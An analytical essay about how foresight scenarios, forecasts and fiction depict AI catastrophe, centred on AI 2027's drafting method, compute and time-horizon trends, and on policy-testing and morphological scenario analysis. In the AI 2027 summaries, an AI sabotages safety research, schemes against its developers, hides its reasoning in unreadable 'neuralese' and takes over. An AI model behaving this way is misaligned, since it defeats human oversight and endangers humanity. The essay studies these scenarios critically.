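# Foresight scenarios and fiction as ways of describing how AI catastrophes could unfold

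## What separates a foresight scenario from a forecast and from fiction?

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe are often asked how it would happen. Some answer with a foresight scenario, which they work out from evidence and expert judgement, and others answer with fiction. Many texts mix the two, which makes it hard for readers to tell how much the author is claiming.

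The catastrophes considered here are human extinction, the death of a large part of humanity, and a permanent loss of human control over the future. Job losses and faulty chatbots can do serious harm, but they are not catastrophes in this sense. Many of the accounts involve superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. An AI takeover happens if such systems gain control over society's decisions and resources and humans cannot win it back. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines all of this in one dated narrative. Eli Lifland, a co-author, describes the plot in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In the worse of the two endings of *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs design their own successors, humans keep a formal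 right of approval but little power, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date, such as "AI will write most new software by 2028." Later events can count for or against it. A foresight scenario is a structured account of one possible future, built from stated evidence and assumptions, and its author may well think it unlikely. A scenario forecast, such as *AI 2027*, is a scenario with dates that its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen. Fiction is a narrative whose events the author picks to serve the story or its point, without claiming they are likely.

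Research can use characters and plot, and a novel can be full of dates and technical detail, so a text's style is a poor guide to whether it is a foresight scenario, a forecast or fiction. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, used scenario-writing as a research method in a survey of 119 people in the European Union. They asked each person for a short story of about 300 words, with a setting, characters and a plot, about how AI that generates text and images might harm the news five years in the future, and then analysed the stories for the harms people expected.

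### Two tests

One test is whether the author was constrained by evidence or by the needs of the story. A novelist can make a machine hesitate because the plot requires it, but a forecaster has to follow the evidence, even when the result is dull. The other test is what could later show the text to be wrong. A novel set in 2035 is no worse if none of its events have happened by then, whereas a forecast for 2035 would be mistaken. A plain foresight scenario is harder to place on this second test. Its author never said the events would happen, so it isn't refuted if they don't, and critics have to challenge its assumptions or find a step that could not follow from the one before.

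In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) gives two reasons to doubt fiction as a guide to the future. Writers and studios earn money by entertaining, and he sees no reason why good entertainment should also be a useful guide. Audiences and critics also rarely criticize a work for misleading them about the future. But an author who aims for accuracy and is judged on it can still be wrong, since Avin also observes that experts who set out to predict AI tend to do badly.

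A small workshop in June 2021 illustrates the tests. AI Impacts, a think tank that studies the future of AI, ran it online over two days. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, invited people to write plausible future histories of the world, criticise the implausible parts of each other's drafts, amend them and repeat. The stories did not need literary merit. In the wider effort, described in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), writers revise until complaints about realism die down.

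Participants took this brief in two quite different ways, as Daniel Kokotajlo later recalled in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. Some, himself included, wrote a timeline that started in the present and attached dates to events. Many others invented a character and described, say, a day in her life in 2035, talking to her AI husband. (His memory of the event is patchy, and he first placed it in 2019, but the contrast is the part he remembers clearly.)

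Both groups may have been equally sincere about what they expected, but a timeline is easier to object to than a story set on a single day. One of the sample criticisms in Kokotajlo's invitation was that the US government would surely do something at that point, and a timeline gives readers many points at which to raise that objection. A story set on one day in 2035 leaves out the fourteen years leading up to it. Later events are also unlikely to prove the story wrong, since someone may well have an AI husband by then and the story doesn't specify how many people do.

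Sun also asked Kokotajlo about the complaint that *AI 2027* is just science fiction. He answered that most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point in an argument, whereas he and his co-authors were at least trying to predict what would happen and had put far more research into getting it right. Readers can inspect the scenario's dates and the reasoning published alongside it, though not the intentions behind it. In their foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues give predictive accuracy as their goal and say that concrete predictions allow people to judge years later who was right. Dates also help before the events arrive, because, as Kokotajlo told jasmi.news, two people who have each written a dated scenario can compare them and find the year in which they diverge.

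These categories still overlap. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make them more engaging, and the foreword includes the joke that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Kokotajlo says the prose became livelier while the events remained the team's best guess. That seems fair for most of the text, but some details are there because the story needs them. A story that runs past the 2028 US election needs a president, so *AI 2027* has JD Vance win, though Kokotajlo says the team was not at all confident that Vance would even run.

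Lifland describes this as a trade-off. He told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the main points, such as timing, misalignment and the role of government, they tried to describe what they thought most likely, then added specifics they knew were improbable. A fair critic would therefore judge the scenario on its timing rather than on details such as Vance's inclusion.

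### Where scenario planning came from

The scenario method developed out of the study of nuclear war. Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947 and worked on a kind of war that nobody had fought. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that this gave a theorist like him an opening, because generals had no experience of such a war to draw on. According to Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), the word "scenario" came from the screenwriter Leo Rosten, who also worked for RAND and offered his colleagues a slightly outdated Hollywood term for the outline of a proposed film. Kahn reached the public with *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960, as INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* recounts, and followed it with *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962. In a passage that opanalytics.ca reproduces, RAND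 claims credit for pioneering "alternative futures" and names Kahn and his colleague Olaf Helmer, but planners in France developed a form of the practice at the same time.

Pierre Wack, an economist at the French arm of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, knew Kahn's approach and wanted to try it on a business. Shell then planned with a computer-driven system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. But the company's own study of what the world would be like in 2000 suggested that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes how Shell began experimenting with scenarios in 1971, recommended them throughout the group in 1973 and then phased out the old system. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the work for *Living in the Futures*. They report that the scenarios of 1971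 and 1972, written before the 1973 oil embargo, described a world in which oil-producing countries held the power and cut production.

Wack gave up on prediction because forecasts fail when planners most need them. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today. That assumption mostly holds, so people come to rely on their forecasts, which then miss major shifts. Wack cites five prominent forecasters whose median forecast in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

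Wack doubted that better technique would fix this. He wanted planners to separate what is already settled from what is still open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, planners can be confident that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later, because the rain has already fallen. Few business questions are that settled, and he thought a single projection was misleading for the rest. Shell's first scenarios were meant to help managers understand how the oil system worked, and only later rounds informed decisions.

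Scenarios also helped with office politics. A story is not a position, as Wilkinson and Kupers put it, so no manager has to be for or against it, and people can discuss an unwelcome future without attacking the chief executive's view. Shell also generally avoided saying which scenario it preferred. Wilkinson and Kupers warn that once a set has a "good" future and a "bad" one, people learn nothing from the good one and don't want to dwell on the bad one. Managers still tried to extract a forecast. When they received three scenarios, they tended to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the planners normally wrote two.

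Plausibility is a loose standard, though. Wack at first told his team to consider any scenario that logic could not rule out, and they ended up with too many to use. The method also owes much of its fame to being right about the 1973 oil crisis. The introduction to Wack's article credits the planners with preparing Shell's management for the crisis, "if not the timing", whereas a forecast that gave a date would be judged on the timing too.

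A version of the argument is still current at RAND. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review with text drafted largely by language models, compares AI forecasts with military planning for a crisis over Taiwan. Defence planners prepare for that crisis because it is plausible and would be grave, without waiting for everyone to agree on its probability. This is a sensible way to decide which futures deserve a plan, but it helps much less in deciding how much to spend on each, which requires estimating how likely they are.

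### Predictive, exploratory and prescriptive scenarios

According to Wilkinson and Kupers, American planners came to attach probabilities to outcomes, French planners cared more about what should happen, and Shell's team avoided both approaches. Börjeson and colleagues later proposed a similar classification, which Kieslich and colleagues adopt. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios address what can happen, and prescriptive scenarios (Börjeson's word is "normative") address how to reach a chosen target.

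*AI 2027* is predictive, while *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, is exploratory. It varies whether AI that automates research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor controls development or several compete. This produces five core scenarios, each with two possible paths, for ten endings in all. Wack might have been wary of this starting point. In his first attempt in France, he crossed two obvious uncertainties to get four scenarios and found that they led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. He valued instead the closer study of the uncertainties that came afterwards.

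*AI 2040*, a prescriptive scenario from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project, is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) described the central proposal as a deal between the major powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. RAND (2025) describes a prescriptive workshop technique called backcasting, in which participants imagine themselves in a future they want and then describe routes that could lead there.

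What counts as an error depends on which of these purposes a scenario serves. If superintelligence arrives in 2031, that alone won't refute *AI 2040*, because *AI 2040* never predicted that governments would follow its advice. It did say that, in its scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 without decisive action. Most recommendations include a similar prediction about what will happen if nobody follows them, and a critic can test it. A critic can also argue that the plan would not work, or that no government would adopt it. A set of exploratory scenarios could instead be criticized if events took a course that none of them had prepared anyone for.

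### The most likely year and the middle year

Even authors who say outright that they are predicting can mean more than one thing by their "best guess" at a date. Suppose a forecaster spreads her expectations for the arrival of superintelligence like this:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 10% | 57% |
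| Later, or never | 43% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely value, which here is 2027 if no later year gets as much as 20%. A forecaster who names 2027 as her most likely year still thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027. The median is the value with half the probability on each side, which here is 2030 because the running total passes 50% during that year. Both accurately summarize the same beliefs. They differ because the possible dates start just ahead of the present and stretch far into the future, which pulls the median later without moving the mode.

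This caused confusion over *AI 2027*. When the team began drafting in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, was 2027. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the original date because 2027 was still the single year he thought most likely and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland's median at publication was 2031.

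Newspapers later reported that the authors had pushed back their date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several of them for comparing the old mode with the date the group's new model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the model's actual median. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. The group concedes that it had not prominently displayed its new mode or its old medians. Comparing the old mode with a new median makes the revision look larger. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years counting from mid-2028. Counting from the middle of 2027, the year in the title, gives about three and a half years.

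Most events in a scenario can't be chosen by taking the mode from a list of years. Whether "the government steps in" is the most likely development depends on whether it counts as one option or as ten different kinds of intervention. Lifland raised a further difficulty on AXRP. Suppose a wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely outcome each month is that it doesn't happen, so an author who always writes down the most likely next step will never include it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story made entirely of likely steps can therefore be less eventful than its author expects the future to be. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such surprises, but he admits that adding more would have given critics easy targets, since any particular one would have been very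 unlikely.

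## How is a single dated scenario such as AI 2027 written?

Daniel Kokotajlo had already written a scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, before *AI 2027*. It grew out of the AI Impacts workshop, where he probably wrote the first version in a couple of hours. By his own rough guess, he then worked on it half-time for two months before posting it in August 2021. He wrote it one year at a time, asking how each year's events would shape the next. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he had been following the field with forecasting in mind, so he knew the trends and could guess how people would react to the technology. He thinks dozens of other people could have done equally well, but they were busy building AI or trying to make it safe.

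The post promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year later, which limited what he could say in public, and he started on the sequel only after leaving in 2024. This time about five people worked full-time for more than half a year. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked alone for the first couple of months. Three others joined later: Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group in Washington; Jonas Vollmer, an investor; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI hardware.

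### One period at a time

Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present and wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025. They then asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and so on until they reached an ending. They say they scrapped the draft and started again many times. Starting over lets writers revise the early years once they know what happens later. For example, if a treaty in 2028 depends on equipment that takes two years to develop, someone in the story has to start developing it by 2026.

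The published version of AI 2027 is based on a draft from December 2024. At the end of that month, the team sent the draft out for the largest of several rounds of comments, and more than 100 people responded. They included specialists in AI governance and technical research, congressional staff, and people at Washington think tanks. The team spent the next couple of months working through the comments while Scott Alexander rewrote the prose. A review this large can catch many mistakes, but correcting a paragraph on export controls doesn't mean endorsing the scenario's date for superintelligence.

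The AI 2027 team reached the catastrophic ending first, and they say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote a second ending to show a more hopeful way things could go from roughly the same starting point. Because they had decided in advance that it would turn out better, the second ending is weaker evidence of what they expected. They also warn readers not to take it as a recommendation.

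In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of its models, Agent-2, in February 2027, and China's leading developer stays a few months behind from then on. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, but it has goals OpenBrain never intended. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its interests, the successor wins the trust of officials, and American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the AIs. The AI that results from it kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4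 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and rebuilds from older models, this time making sure humans can read the AI's reasoning. Humans keep control, but only a small group of executives and officials holds it.

### Extending the compute trend

The events of 2025 and 2026 rest mostly on trends that people had already measured. Training compute, the amount of computation that goes into making a model, is the easiest to follow. Researchers count it in operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. The scenario's own chart has three points:

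| Model | Operations | Release | Increase on previous model | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | mid-2020 | | |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | March 2023 | 67 times | about 4.6 times |
| Agent-1 (fictional) | 4 × 10²⁷ | early 2026 | 200 times | about 6 times |

Over the whole period, compute grows about 13,000-fold in less than six years, or a little over fivefold a year. Compute for leading models grew at a similar rate over the previous decade, about four- to fivefold a year. The rate for the second step depends a good deal on the dates used. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts GPT-4's training in mid-2022, well before its release. Counting from then until Agent-1 finishes training in February 2026 gives growth of about 4.5 times a year rather than 6.

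The *Compute Forecast* is one of several supplements, collected on the AI Futures Project's *Research* page, in which the team justifies numbers that the story only states. Dean calculates Agent-1's figure from chips, not by extending a line through GPT-3 and GPT-4.

He measures the world's supply in H100s, a common AI chip from Nvidia that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. While OpenBrain trains Agent-1, from July 2025 to February 2026, he expects the world to have the equivalent of 18 million of them. The leading company uses 9% of these and devotes 40% of its own share to training, which comes to 648,000 chips. If they run at 30% of their theoretical speed, the rate Dean uses for the company's overall compute budget, then in eight months (about 21 million seconds) they perform:

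648,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 21,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ operations

Dean carries the trend forward by assuming that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.25-fold each year, because chips become 1.35 times as efficient and factories make about 1.65 times as many. He also assumes that the leading company's share grows about 1.5-fold a year, so its compute grows 3.4-fold.

Dean projects that worldwide spending on AI data centres will rise from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, and that the leading company's annual revenue will rise from $4 billion to $140 billion. The trend therefore depends on customers and investors continuing to spend at this pace, and on suppliers of memory and chip packaging keeping up.

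Some of this growth has to stop eventually. The leading company uses about 20% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2027, and if its share kept growing by half each year, it would be using all of them by the end of 2031. Training runs can't keep getting longer either, and part of the jump from GPT-4 to Agent-1 comes from training for eight months instead of about three.

For the two or three years that the scenario needs, though, Dean's assumption was a reasonable one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast was for "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre power in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, growth would slow to about 2.5 times a year. Dean had projected around 10 gigawatts for the leading company. (Power is only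 a rough guide to computation, since newer chips do more with each watt.)

Agent-1 was still well beyond any model that existed when the scenario came out. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ operations. Agent-1 would need up to 40 times that number a year later.

### The curve behind the date

The other trend is in what the models can do with this compute. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite METR's finding that the time horizon for coding doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months from 2024 onwards. They reasoned that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 an AI could succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take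 people years. In the scenario, this is enough for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The scenario's dates depend heavily on the trend speeding up. Suppose a model can manage one-hour tasks in April 2025. If the length of task it can manage, its horizon, doubles every four months, it will reach about 54 hours in March 2027, a little over a working week. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, takes eleven doublings, which at four months each would take until the end of 2028. If each doubling instead takes 15% less time than the one before, all eleven fit into about 22 months. But that curve can't continue for long, because the horizon would become infinite after about 27 months.

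In this example, the speed-up brought the date forward by almost two years, but in early 2025 there was little data to show whether it would last. The team combined the curve with estimates of how far METR's tasks differ from real work, and they say they were highly uncertain about what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. All of their forecasters put 2027 among the most likely years.

In 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, published a well-known critique of the timelines model. According to jasmi.news, titotal suggested that, given the model's errors, *AI 2027* had created a dangerous illusion of certainty. When Jasmine Sun asked Kokotajlo about this, he shared the worry. He said that this exact scenario was extremely unlikely and that the team tries to present it as one branch of a tree of possible futures. He wanted other people to write more branches, but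 a contest for alternative scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them very poor.

In his answer, Kokotajlo explains how readers should interpret the story but doesn't defend the model, and a caveat about uncertainty can't correct a wrong calculation. The AI Futures Project released a revised timelines model in December 2025.

The disputed curve directly supports only the March 2027 date for the superhuman coder, but the later dates depend on it too, because AI 2027 forecasts the remaining milestones as intervals counted from that point. It also expects those intervals to be longer if the coder arrives later. So a reader who rejects the curve should also reject the dates of December 2027 for superintelligence and 2030 for extinction. Dean's estimates of chip production don't depend on the curve, and neither does the argument that training can give an AI goals its developers never intended.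 Much the same plot could begin in 2031, though the chips and the president would be different.

From March 2027 onwards, *AI 2027* also depends on something close to a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster without needing many more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, point out that it is unclear whether compute can keep growing at its current rate until 2030. Their model rules out a software-only singularity because it assumes that better algorithms themselves depend on investment in compute, so slower growth in compute also means slower growth in time horizons. Readers who find this assumption more realistic will expect the story to stall from March 2027.

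### When AI does the research

Dean's table shows the change. Agent-2 takes 2 × 10²⁸ operations to train, a thousand times as many as GPT-4. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add only about 10²⁸ operations, yet within nine months the story goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. By then, nearly all the acceleration comes from AI systems that discover better ways to train AI.

Kokotajlo and colleagues express this with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. In a footnote on why the March figure isn't higher, they call it their uncertain best guess. Dean gives an average of 2,000 for the last quarter of 2027.

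AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, and then how much AI would speed them up. A step that would take people five years takes six months if AI makes research ten times as fast. AI 2027 also allows for diminishing returns. In one example, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year. If AI made research 100 times as fast, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before reaching physical limits.

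This breakdown is sensible, but nobody had data on research by AI systems that outperform every human, because no such systems existed. AI 2027 describes its forecast as "substantially more grounded" up to 2026 than afterwards. It says events could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster than in the story while AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. At the slowest pace, a year of events starting in January 2027 would last until the end of 2031.

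Dean also separates his better-informed forecasts from his guesses. He describes his sections on how many chips the world will make and who will use them as relatively informed and independent of the story. He calls the section on how the leading company will divide its compute "a best guess not an informed forecast". The Agent-1 calculation's 40% for training comes from that section, so the scenario's numbers include some guesswork well before 2027.

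### Games and guesses

The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises to help them write the politics of 2027 and after. In these role-plays, participants act as governments, companies or AI systems and decide their moves in turn. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that when the drafting reached "the really crazy parts" of 2027, they would stop, play several games and use what happened as inspiration. They considered turning a complete game into the scenario but decided to write it from scratch.

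His favourite result came from a player who asked whether very capable AIs could build a lie detector that worked on humans. The organisers thought they probably could. American and Chinese negotiators had been stuck on how either side would know that the other was keeping to a treaty, and now each country could question the other's entire leadership every day about cheating. The president also began testing his own officials for loyalty and found that many had been pretending, which set off a domestic crisis with a coup and a countercoup.

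Very little of this appears in *AI 2027*. In a footnote to the hopeful ending, *AI 2027* raises the idea that the White House might have used a lie detector to convince China that its AI was deceiving it, but dismisses it because China wouldn't trust a device built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs could sabotage one built in China. The idea came from a game, but the authors used their own judgement to decide what to do with it. A game can turn up a move that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how likely real leaders are to make that move, and 25 games are far too few to estimate it from.

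The team had even less evidence for predicting elections. While working on an early draft, they thought they would have to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential race, but then realised they would publish after the vote. They asked people in Washington how the 2028 race was developing, but nobody knew, so Vance's win in the scenario is only their best guess. An earlier draft also had California pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill, but the bill failed, and the published version has essentially no meaningful regulation of AI.

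The election has little effect on the plot, because the treaty with China is already in place by the time Americans vote. Other guesses matter far more, such as the guess that researchers catch Agent-4 scheming. Both endings depend on this discovery, which leads to the leaked memo and the committee's vote. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it "very plausible" that such scheming would go unnoticed.

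AI 2027 also assumes that by spring 2027 the leading AIs will reason in streams of numbers that humans can't read, called "neuralese". As far as the authors knew when they wrote it, no leading company had yet built this into its best models. If AIs were still thinking in mostly honest English at that stage, their misalignment would be much easier to notice, and the authors say the story would be importantly different and more optimistic. Critics could reasonably focus on this assumption, since it bears directly on whether the catastrophe happens.

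### What the authors say they learned

Kokotajlo recommends writing scenarios even to people who have no interest in publishing them, because he thinks the exercise teaches the writer something. While working on *What 2026 Looks Like*, he had to imagine a year in which everybody was talking to chatbots. People would obviously ask the chatbots how they felt, so he had to decide what the chatbots would answer. Companies might train them to give dull, company-approved answers, and customers might then demand more personality. He told jasmi.news that he wouldn't have thought about any of this if he hadn't been writing the scenario year by year.

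Another example comes from an unpublished scenario that he wrote at OpenAI. He realised that when one company pulls ahead, its rivals have a reason to raise the alarm about safety and ask for regulation, because it would slow the leader rather than them. *AI 2027* includes a version of this, in which the companies trailing OpenBrain call for immediate regulation in July 2027, but OpenBrain already has the president's support.

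Kokotajlo describes finding new questions, and a dated story seems well suited to that because the writer can't skip a year. His account is weaker evidence that the answers are right. A writer who notices that lagging companies might call for regulation still has to find out whether they do. People who spend half a year thinking about AI would presumably also notice a good deal without writing a story.

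### Testing a policy by writing the world it would work in

The AI Futures Project later turned this way of thinking into a test for policy proposals. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether every actor has already done what best serves its interests. If every such scenario requires someone to ignore their own incentives, the proposal probably has a problem.

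One of the group's examples is liability, a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose it is 2027 and OpenBrain is using Agent-4 to do research 50 times as fast, without knowing whether Agent-4 is trustworthy. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of its AI if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it shuts Agent-4 down. The threat of a lawsuit doesn't help much with that decision, because a company that fears losing the race to China worries more about that than about damages, and no court will be left to award damages if the AI takes over. Liability might have stopped some risky public releases earlier on, but OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally.

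A supporter of liability could reply that the law isn't meant for this danger. If the main worry is criminals misusing AI, the courts will still exist afterwards, so the company will have good reason to be careful. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and also that a modest policy may be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem. It objects to people who themselves expect a race and misaligned AI but still propose liability as the solution. Liability does badly in the world of *AI 2027*, and how much that counts against it depends on how likely one thinks that world is.

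The group regards the test as a minimum standard. It compares a proposal to a construction firm's bid, which should include a blueprint, although nobody would hire a firm just because it had submitted one. It also lists some drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, and it doesn't show which parts the author is sure of, because it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability". A writer may also become attached to one scenario and design policies that work only there, so the group recommends testing policies in several scenarios.

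One commenter on the post disputed the idea that countries follow their interests, citing erratic tariffs and export controls. The group had partly allowed for this in a footnote, which lets actors behave irrationally as long as the writer gives the reason. That seems right to me as a rule for writers, but it makes the test easier to pass, because a writer can attribute almost any convenient decision to a leader's whim.

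### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published in July 2026, applies this test to its own recommendations. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder, but realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and they say this also changed their real policy priorities.

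The scenario described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) starts in a world much like that of *AI 2027* but follows a different rule for what happens next. America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. China therefore needs a reason to agree to an enforced tie. In the story, it shares the American worry that events are moving too fast, and it is also losing the race, so a tie would be an improvement.

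Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This helps set the plan's schedule, because the two countries have to get what they need from the deal before a hidden project could catch up.

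In the early 2030s they let AI advance under a shared limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant humans, keep them in heavily guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040, soon after humans decide they can trust the AIs with some powers of government. Alexander says that this final step comes so quickly "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that long.

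The AI Futures Project says the plan is "plausible enough to aim for". The authors wrote supplements to answer the usual objections about incentives as they apply to the verification scheme and China's motives. America is the only actor whose behaviour they chose to stipulate instead of working it out from its incentives. One reader of the announcement argued that a real government that feared superintelligence would be strongly tempted to take over the AI companies, and complained that the scenario leaves this possibility out. A recommendation to the American government has to assume that the government might follow it, but this plan needs Washington to act wisely for more than a decade.

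## How can pathways to catastrophe be mapped without telling one story?

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on researchers catching an AI that is scheming against them. Readers who think the AI would go undetected have to work out for themselves what would happen next. More stories would help only if someone chose them to cover the range of possible futures, and people tend to write the future they already have in mind. Some researchers instead work out the possible routes to catastrophe from a list of uncertainties, or backward from the catastrophe itself.

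### Combining nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations developed its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 with a method called morphological analysis. Researchers list the features in which futures could differ, combine every possible value of each feature with every value of the others, and throw out the combinations that make no sense. The team began with 25 features that could change major decisions about AI. It then dropped those that matter mainly through their effect on something else, such as a global economic crisis, and those that largely follow from something else, such as job losses. Nine remained:

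| Feature | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make AI research and development at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails against misuse | safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | a known method gives AIs their developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge their work |
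| Narrow US lead over China | the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | both governments have launched huge projects to win the race |
| Multilateral safety agreement | at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accept binding limits |

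Nine features with two possible values each give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team looked for pairs and triplets of values that didn't belong together, which is much quicker than judging 512 futures one at a time. It decided, for example, that the American and Chinese governments wouldn't enter an all-out race unless AI could already automate research. Ruling out a race without that automation removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. The team also ruled out a clear front-runner combined with a narrow American lead and no international agreement. Together, these two rules leave 336 combinations. The team sorted the combinations that passed all its rules into about ten groups and drafted a year-by-year story for each group.

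Most of the judgement lies in choosing the rules that exclude combinations of features. For example, governments might well start racing years before AI automates research because they expect it to, but the rule about races excludes every such future. An error in a definition can matter just as much. The table of features defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the front-runner rule describes it as at least a year. If the lead is less than a year, the rule makes sense, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. If the lead is at least a year, there is no contradiction, and the rule excludes 64 of the 512 combinations for no good reason.

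The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. The share of the ten endings that go badly therefore shouldn't be treated as a probability. The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about every path and the decisions that lead to it.

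Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts, in writing and in online discussions. They came from universities, civil society and government, and the team excluded people with direct ties to industry. The team had assumed that a race between the United States and China would end in open conflict, but some feedback suggested a long standoff instead, so the Arms Race scenario now has an ending for each. Because Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the experts, and the team used the compute projections from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for most of its own, agreement between the two projects isn't independent confirmation.

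In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) present finished stories and plot them on a chart by the speed and concentration of AI development. The chart is mainly a guide for readers, and they say that the positions are approximate and the axes not precisely defined. They chose morphological analysis because it can handle more than two dimensions, so Pierre Wack's complaint about building scenarios by crossing two obvious uncertainties applies to their work less than the chart suggests.

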